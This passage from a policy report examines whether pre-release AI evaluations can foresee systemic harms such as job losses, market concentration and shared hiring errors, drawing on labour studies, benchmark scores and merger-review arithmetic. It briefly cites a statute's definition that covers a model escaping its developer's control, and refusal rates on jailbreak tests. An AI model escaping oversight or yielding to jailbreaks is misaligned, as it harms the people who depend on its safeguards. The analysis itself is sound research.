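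The Code's open-ended search for risks therefore leaves companies to decide whether slow economic harms are systemic, though the Code gives them reasons to consider it. OpenAI draws on outside research and market analyses to identify risks, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists only the four that the Code names. That document is a public summary, so the fuller version may list others.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a narrower definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful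 human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

These thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are far lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, but they exclude job displacement just as clearly. If a million workers each lost $1,000 in wages, the total would be $1 billion, but lost wages are not property damage, and a million separate decisions by employers are not a single incident. Legislators could not make companies assess slow harms by lowering the thresholds unless they also removed the single-incident requirement.

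### How often evaluators look beyond the model

Two reviews have measured how much evaluation covers effects on people and society. In one, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sorted the evaluations they had collected in October 2023 into three layers. They found that 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

The percentages are shares of the evaluations in the collection, so a small benchmark counts as much as a year-long workplace study. A low share for systemic impact does not prove neglect, since one good labour-market study might be more useful than fifty benchmarks. The collection also predates the first frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and it covers the research field as a whole, so it cannot show what share of a developer's pre-release tests would fall into each layer today.

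A 2025 review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked more directly at what developers publish about social impacts such as bias, invasion of privacy and environmental harm. It drew on 186 reports that developers had released with their models, 183 sources of evaluations from after release, and interviews with developers. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not establish facts that only the developer knows, such as where the training data came from.

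The interviews help explain the decline. Developers often gave these disclosures low priority unless customers wanted them or a regulation required them, which suggests that the wording of the law affects what companies report. The review considers the labour of people who help build AI systems, for example by moderating content, but not that of people whose work AI might replace. A developer could therefore do well in every category without having examined job displacement.

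### The case for and against a narrow scope

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented version 2 as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". It set a high threshold for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This matters when time is short, as when SecureBio had four days to examine Astra's abilities in biology. A longer list of dangers would have left less time for each unless OpenAI had also extended the testing period.

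A narrow scope also keeps tests tied to decisions a developer can make. After finding that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, limited access to its most advanced hacking skills and trained it to refuse more dangerous requests. OpenAI could then check whether the training had worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

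A similar sequence is hard to imagine for job losses. A developer would have to decide how many lost jobs were too many and which occupations to protect, and few people would want a private company to make those choices. Holding back the model also might not save the jobs if a competitor released a similar one a month later.

Critics of a narrow scope answer that companies and governments treat a harm as absent when nobody measures it. OpenAI's wording for Astra shows how this could happen. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". This is precise to anyone who knows the framework's definition of severe harm and its three categories, but other readers could easily take it to mean that Astra is safe in general.

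The history of persuasion supports a more limited version of the criticism. Persuasion is no longer a formal part of OpenAI's decision to release a model, but the company still studies how persuasive its models are and investigates influence operations, so it has not dismissed the harm. Job displacement and market concentration were never a formal part of release decisions.

Test results also constrain decisions less than defenders of a narrow scope suggest. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 has a more sensible structure but generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge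 that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The argument about decisions is a good reason not to give job losses a threshold that blocks a release. It is a weaker reason for not studying them, because OpenAI's Research Categories cover harms that it studies without having to set such a threshold. The Free Press Journal reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that one of the two ways AI could go very badly is for power to become concentrated in a single person or company. If OpenAI made that a Research Category, it would have to work out how the harm could develop and try to measure it.

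## Can tests of a model predict job losses?

To forecast job losses before a release, a developer could test which paid tasks its model does well, then estimate which occupations consist largely of those tasks. Researchers already do both. But predicting how many jobs will be lost also requires knowing how employers, customers and competitors will respond, which tests of the model don't measure.

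### Tests of paid work

OpenAI built a test called GDPval, after gross domestic product, to measure how well models do the work of professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

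For a published subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work from the models and a professional. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested for the launch in September 2025, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI now has a second version of the test for internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on that version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

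The original GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the prompt and allows one attempt. Most jobs also involve finding out what the task is, and models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context. The test leaves out physical work and work that depends on talking to other people.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects, but its rate would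 still have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

Other tests use messier work. In AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a model has to piece together information from thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria. A month later, none of six models, including two newer leaders, reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

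| Test | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, at its launch in September 2025 | How often experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | Share of whole projects a client would accept | 16.1% |
| AA-Briefcase, 2026 | Share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion | 3% |
| Epoch's own work, October 2026 | Average score against Epoch's criteria | 65% |

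None of these percentages is a share of jobs. A model that meets two-thirds of the criteria for a report may save a worker most of a day, or no time if finding and correcting the mistakes takes as long as writing the report without the model.

### Indices of exposed occupations

An exposure index estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could do or assist with. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They rate how suitable each task is for AI and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation.

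*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses ratings of how susceptible tasks are to language models. Eloundou and three co-authors produced these ratings, partly with GPT-4. The paper also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which records how often people ask Claude for help with each occupation's tasks. The index separates requests that hand a task over to the model from requests in which the model supports a person's work.

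A developer could produce the first kind of index before release, because it requires only a list of tasks and a judgement of the model's abilities. The second kind requires records of use, which a developer would have only for earlier models before release. Those records may not show how people will use a more capable model.

### From a score to a number of jobs

Before a model can affect employment, employers have to adopt it. In September 2023, ten months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

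Employers then have to reorganise work around the model, and the tasks it can't do may limit what they gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Coding activity, measured in saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to an MIT Sloan article on the study. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not grow.

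Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to parts of the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified calculation shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. Suppose that output *Y* depends equally on the amount of coding *C* and the amount of other human work *H*, each set to 1 at the start. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

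*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. A manager who wanted more finished software would need more human work, which could mean hiring.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between use and output. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by US developers on GitHub but had raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

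Employment also depends on how prices change and how customers respond. Suppose that 100,000 people work in an occupation and their pay makes up three-quarters of the price of what they sell. AI then replaces 40% of the labour needed for each unit of work. If the AI costs almost nothing to run and competition forces employers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 30%.

The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly customers respond. If it is constant, a price that falls to 0.7 of its old level multiplies the quantity they buy by 0.7^(−*ε*). Each unit now takes 0.6 times as much labour, so

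employment after ÷ employment before = 0.6 × 0.7^(−*ε*)

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 20% more and employment falls by 28%, to about 72,000 people. Tax returns might be like this, since few people would file more of them if the price fell. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy about twice as much and employment rises by 22%, to about 122,000. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.4.

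The model and its test score are the same in both cases. The result also changes if employers keep some of the saving as profit:

| Fall in price | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40% | −40% | −40% |
| 10% | −37% | −33% | −26% |
| 30% | −28% | −14% | +22% |

Even a perfect capability evaluation would help estimate only one number in this calculation, the 40%. That number also depends on whether employers choose to hand over all the work the model can do, and whether staff who rely on it keep the skills to check it. The elasticity depends on how customers respond to price, and the price depends on competition between employers.

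The calculation also assumes that people in the occupation will keep doing the same kind of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that technology complements workers most strongly when it leads to new products and tasks at which people have an advantage. Exposure indices are built from lists of existing tasks, so they largely miss this effect.

### Employment since ChatGPT

So far, researchers have found little sign of mass job losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach the same conclusion using monthly records, up to June 2026, for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers from the payroll company ADP. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations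 most exposed to AI.

They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment in the more exposed group ended about 19% lower than in the less exposed group (0.89 against 1.10). Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, since young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Base salaries changed little. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and stayed flat or rose in those where AI mainly supports workers.

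Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed occupations, the difference for young workers is 18 percentage points. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, it shrinks to 9 points and becomes only marginally significant. That adjustment might remove a separate shock to educated workers, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it might also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at what people learn from formal education.

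The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in a national survey. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

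Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. AI and remote work were each linked to a decline in early-career hiring when considered separately. When the study considered them together, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI became much weaker and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

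The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work. A plausible reason is that managers find it harder to train new staff at a distance. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

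The timing partly supports this explanation. Junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, as the economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that exposed occupations were already in relative decline before ChatGPT. But those occupations had boomed early in the pandemic, and by November 2022 they had only returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019. Over the next three and a half years they fell about 17 points further. The end of the pandemic boom would not explain that later decline.

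Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. Accounting for how often employers offer remote work reduced the 18-point difference only to 15 points. They found a similar pattern in jobs that are hard to do from home, where the more exposed occupations include bank tellers and receptionists. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

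Deming argues that remote work also made junior office jobs easier to give to AI, by dividing them into separate, digitally recorded tasks. If so, some of the decline would not have happened without both remote work and AI.

Unemployment figures don't settle the dispute. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But Employ America shows that graduates' position had been worsening relative to other workers for years before firms used much AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

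Employment and unemployment can rise together. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the number of graduates working in more exposed US occupations grew while unemployment among graduates from those occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. More people were moving in and out of these jobs. Anyone forecasting "job losses" would have to specify whether they meant fewer jobs or more people losing one.

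### How long the effects took to measure

Researchers detected the earliest effects in freelance work, where clients can stop hiring at short notice. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Effects on ordinary employment took much longer to establish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap among young workers in August 2025, two years and nine months after the launch. By their current measure, the gap was 15% at that time and reached 19% almost a year later. Demirer and colleagues published their comparison of coding and finished software in May 2026, three and a half years after the launch and after three generations of coding tools.

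Testing for a few more months would not have been enough. If the 19% gap grew evenly over the 43 months to June 2026, it widened by less than half a percentage point a month, so a two-month trial would have had to detect a difference of under one point. Even with two years of data, the 2.2-point gap in the national survey could not be distinguished from zero.

No one can attribute the effect to a single model either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others released many models during those 43 months, and employers could switch between them or use several at once. The exposure ratings describe occupations, so a firm that uses no AI counts as exposed if its staff do exposed work. ADP's records don't identify firms, so researchers can't match them to data on which firms adopted AI.

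Better records would solve only part of this problem. An employer may stop hiring trainees because it expects next year's model to do their work, or because a competitor using another model has taken its customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce. This is some evidence that AI use matters, but it does not separate Claude's effect from that of other models popular in the same states.

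### Task scores as an early warning

Patwardhan and colleagues accept that GDPval does not measure employment. They argue that it is still useful because statistics on adoption and growth reveal an effect only after it has begun, whereas a capability test can show, before many firms use a model, which work it could do. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) makes a similar case, noting that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use.

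Exposure ratings offer a rough check on this argument. In the ADP data, about 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations gained young workers after November 2022, compared with about 60% of the least exposed fifth. Predicting growth for every occupation in the least exposed group would have been right about 60% of the time, and predicting no growth for every occupation in the most exposed group would have been right about 70% of the time. That is better than guessing, although remote work or education may account for some of the accuracy.

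The same forecast would have been wrong for older workers. An exposure rating is the same for a 24-year-old programmer and a 45-year-old one, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The ratings also would not have shown where people would hand tasks over to AI and where they would use it for support, a difference that was closely related to young workers' losses. Researchers learned how people used AI from conversations with models already on the market.

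Test scores can also conflict. In September 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching professionals on almost half of their tasks. The Remote Labor Index, published the following month, showed that AI could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. By then the gap among young workers had reached 15%. If AI caused even part of that gap, it can reduce hiring even when it scores very low on whole projects, perhaps because an employer can do without a trainee once AI handles a few of the trainee's tasks.

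Researchers can still use these scores to choose which fields to study. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months is a good reason to start recording prices, orders and hiring in freelance design and animation now, before most clients have changed how they buy such work. Those records could later supply data to the systems that monitor AI's effects after release. They could also help establish whether the elasticity of demand in each field is closer to 0.5 or to 2, which no further testing of the model would reveal.

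## Can tests of a model detect market concentration?

The number of jobs that survive automation depends partly on whether competition forces employers to pass their savings on to customers. AI could weaken that competition if it led to market concentration, where a few companies make most of the sales. Concentration isn't always harmful, since a company may sell most of a product because it makes the best one. But it can leave customers with so few alternatives that a seller can raise prices or let quality slip without losing much business.

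### How AI could concentrate markets

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it serves. If training costs $2 billion and serving each customer costs $10, a developer with 200 million customers can cover its costs by charging each of them $20, while one with 10 million has to charge $210. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the research organisation RAND's view that the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many other products, has some features of a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several.

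A new developer also needs chips and enough electricity to run them. The same paper describes a "near monopoly" of the manufacturer TSMC in advanced semiconductors, and a "near-total monopoly" of ASML in one type of machine used to make them. Companies that have already reserved chips and power therefore have an advantage over newcomers, who can't quickly buy the same supply. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds that good training data is scarce and that companies compete for skilled staff. It also argues that people are drawn to a single assistant for everything, so a small company with a better model for one field may struggle to find customers.

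Data from users could widen a leader's advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which customers' data improves a product, which then attracts more customers. If this feedback is strong enough and the data keeps its value long enough, the market tends towards a single supplier even if nobody behaves unfairly. The paper argues that the feedback was weak when developers trained mainly on public text and has grown stronger as they train on human feedback and machine-generated data. How much real developers gain from their users' data has to be measured separately.

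Some companies also control how AI reaches customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a company that rents out computing power, builds models, puts them into its own office software and distributes them through its own operating system. A customer that has adapted its data, security and staff training to these products will find it expensive to leave. Models that appear to compete may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

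A company can gain such control by buying a supplier or a distributor, with mixed effects. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merger between a model developer and a company that deploys its model removes the licence fee between them, which makes adapting the model to customers' needs more worthwhile. But the deploying company can no longer switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt.

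None of these mechanisms is a property of the model itself. Suppose two companies release identical models on the same day. One is a start-up, and the other sells the office software that most businesses already use. Every capability and propensity evaluation would give the same results for both models. But the start-up's model would give customers another choice, while the software company could bundle its model with software that customers already buy, leaving rival assistants with few buyers.

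### How competition authorities assess the harm in advance

Competition authorities review many large mergers before the companies can complete them. This review is also a test before release, but it examines a deal and its market instead of a product.

The authority first defines the market. In principle, it looks for the smallest group of products on which a single seller could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise. If too many customers would switch to another product, the authority adds that product to the group and repeats the test. Next, it sets out a theory of harm, which explains how the deal could hurt competition. For example, the buyer might be removing a current or future competitor, or buying a supplier so that it can give rivals worse access to what the supplier sells.

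To measure concentration, authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percentage points. For four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is close to zero in a market of many tiny sellers and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. A merger of the two smallest companies above would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

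Under guidelines from 2023, US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800, as Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman explain in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023). This merger would meet both conditions.

The index can also measure the difference between the two identical models. Suppose the new model wins a tenth of the market whoever owns it. A start-up would take those customers from all four companies in proportion to their size, while the largest company would take them from its three rivals.

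| Event | Market shares afterwards (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The two smallest companies merge | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 |
| A start-up releases the model | 36, 27, 18, 9, 10 | 2,530 |
| The largest company releases the same model | 50, 25, 16.7, 8.3 | 3,472 |

The same model lowers the index by 470 points in one case and raises it by about 470 in the other. The calculation uses no test scores, and it depends on market shares after release, which nobody knows in advance.

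The result also depends on how the authority defines the market. If the four companies make up only half of a wider market, and 50 small sellers with 1% each make up the rest, the index is 800 instead of 3,000. The merger would then add only 100 points and would not trigger the presumption. Authorities disagree about market boundaries. In February 2026 the US Department of Justice cleared the merger of the picture libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock without conditions, partly because it saw AI image generators as growing competition. The UK authority required Shutterstock to sell its editorial business, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

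Merger review also begins only when companies make a deal, so a company that comes to dominate a market by releasing a better model doesn't need anyone's approval.

### How well merger reviews predict

Researchers can check these forecasts by measuring prices after a merger. Bhattacharya and colleagues did so for large mergers between makers of US consumer goods, such as canned soup and coffee, from 2006 to 2017. According to the Kogod School of Business, the final sample covered 47 deals across 129 product markets. The average price change ranged from a 0.6% fall to a 1.0% rise, depending on the method. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

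Mergers that raised the index more also tended to raise prices more. In an earlier version of the study, each extra 100 points on the index came with an extra price rise of about 0.3 percentage points. On that estimate, a merger that raised the index by 400 points would raise prices by about 1.2 percentage points more than one that left it unchanged. A rise in the index is a useful warning sign, but it is a weak forecast for any single merger because price changes vary by several percentage points. The sample also leaves out mergers that the authorities blocked or that companies never proposed, which may hide part of the relationship.

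Authorities can make a more detailed forecast by simulating how the merged company and its rivals would set prices. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with actual prices after 101 consumer-goods mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger changes than occurred, but they identified the mergers with large effects better than concentration thresholds did.

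Companies often defend a merger by promising savings. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026) point out in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely* that a merger that gives a company more market power needs larger savings to benefit society. As their title suggests, such mergers may be the least likely to deliver them. One reason could be that a merger that lets companies raise prices is profitable even without savings.

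Forecasts are harder for digital companies, whose products are often free and change quickly. Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, reviewed several decisions by UK authorities, including the clearance of Facebook's purchase of Instagram in August 2012. The authority concluded that Instagram, then a photo app without advertising, was not especially well placed to compete with Facebook for advertisers in the short run.

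Instagram began to earn advertising revenue in Britain in 2015, and its British users rose from 14 million in March of that year to 26 million in September 2018. Argentesi and colleagues think the authority may have underestimated Instagram's potential and should have examined what makes advertisers choose one platform over another. They also criticise the usual two-year horizon for predicting developments such as new competition. For this merger, that period would have ended in 2014, before Instagram sold any advertising in Britain.

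Even with six years of hindsight, reviewers could not determine whether Facebook's merger with Instagram had harmed competition. Facebook had given Instagram better infrastructure and advertising expertise, and nobody could observe how Instagram would have grown without that help. Studies of AI after release face the same problem when no comparison group remains.

*Developing thinking in merger assessment* cites a British government review that found authorities had blocked none of the more than 400 acquisitions made by the five largest digital companies in the ten years to 2018. That record could mean that authorities were too lenient or that most of the deals were harmless. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of stricter enforcement, reviewed mergers that critics had expected to be disastrous and concluded that most were "largely benign but pose a set of tradeoffs".

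### What authorities have found in AI markets

In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. The status would let the CMA impose specific rules on Microsoft's conduct, as Mondaq's *Getting Down To Business?* explains. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the software, which includes Word, Excel and increasingly the AI assistant Copilot. The CMA found that Microsoft's strength comes from the barriers customers face in switching. It plans to examine whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

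Microsoft rejects the CMA's view and told reporters that customers can use all its products alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA has until February 2027 to make a final decision. The CMA's concern about Copilot has little to do with how well it performs in tests, because even a mediocre assistant could win customers if it came with software they already depended on.

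The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report in January 2025 on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The three cloud companies, which also develop their own models, had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could lock in customers, deprive start-ups of essential inputs and reveal sensitive information. These are possible harms, and the report did not measure any losses to customers.

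The CMA had earlier identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia (Kirkwood, 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*). One of its concerns was that companies that control essential inputs might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.

A similar theory of harm applies to Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face's platform has more than 18 million users, who have shared at least 3 million models (UA.News, *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*). Reuters reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether Nvidia would gain control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's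 purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is of little use here. Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face hosts models, so the deal could leave the index unchanged in both markets. Any harm would come later, for instance if Nvidia made the platform work less well with rivals' chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised to keep the platform open to all chips and clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department's questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

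Other deals avoid automatic review. In a $20 billion arrangement, Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip start-up Groq and hired its leaders without buying the company. According to Mondaq, many such deals fall outside US merger notification rules. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency had begun to examine whether companies use such deals to avoid notification.

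### Evidence of strong competition

Competition among models looks much stronger than competition among chip suppliers. The lead has changed often, and in September 2025 an Anthropic model scored best on OpenAI's own GDPval test. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to follow the best closed models within months. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. Even Nvidia has challengers. NDTV notes that Google and Broadcom design processors together and that AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several AI developers.

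Concentration figures can miss this kind of rivalry. If the two largest companies in the earlier example swapped their shares of 40% and 30% every year, the index would stay at 3,000, although neither company could safely neglect its customers. But when a new model becomes the best, customers are protected only if they can switch to it. A company that has built its systems around one supplier may stay with that supplier through several changes in which model is best.

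Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs may be falling faster. Suppose a service costs $8 to provide and sells for $10, and better chips and software then cut the cost to $1.60 and the price to $4. Customers pay 60% less, but the seller's margin has grown from 20% of the price to 60%. Authorities need data on costs as well as prices to tell whether competition is working.

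Open-weight models may be the strongest of these constraints, because a customer can run one without its developer's permission. They limit what closed developers can charge for similar work. They do less to limit the power of companies that supply the chips or host the downloads.

### Whether safety testing protects large developers

Safety tests could reduce competition, because their cost depends little on how many customers a developer has. A testing programme that cost $20 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Some tests are expensive. One testing company put the price of an unpublished software vulnerability at $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 100 of them would cost $5 million to $10 million.

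There is little direct evidence of this effect. Testing costs alone seem unlikely to exclude a company that can afford to train a frontier model. In the earlier example, $20 million would be 1% of the cost of training. The burden would matter more if legislators extended the same duties to much smaller developers.

Required safeguards may affect market concentration more than the tests do. Classifiers that screen requests work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A law that required such safeguards would therefore be hardest on open-weight developers, who provide some of the strongest competition. Legislators should weigh this effect, though it doesn't justify ignoring a dangerous capability.

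Restricted access, such as Anthropic's limits on Mythos, can also affect competition between customers. A security company with access could find software flaws that a rival with the public version would miss. If developers mostly choose large, established customers because they are easier to vet, small security companies may fall behind for reasons unrelated to their skill. Published criteria for access would make such favouritism easier to detect.

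Restrictions can also hurt the leading developer. While OpenAI withholds a model or limits its use, competitors have time to catch up. That gives every developer a reason to want shared rules, such as the common standards OpenAI proposed in November.

An agreement between competitors about when to release products can restrict competition. In February 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice asked the public how they should update guidance from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, Mondaq reports. Developers could probably defend an agreement to share safety findings more easily than a joint decision to delay their models, because a delay would directly limit what customers can buy.

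## What harms appear only when many people and systems use the same models?

Customers can share a risk even in a market with several strong suppliers, because each customer chooses a model without considering what the others have chosen. An employer or hospital acts sensibly when it buys the most accurate model available, but if they all do this, they may make the same mistakes, produce similar work, or run AI agents that affect one another in ways nobody intended.

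### Shared errors

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. A test of any one employer's system would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

Real screening tools fall between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that screened 3.4 million job applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and machine-learning models then selected which applicants to recommend. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, sometimes across employers. Of the people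 who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, far more than chance would explain.

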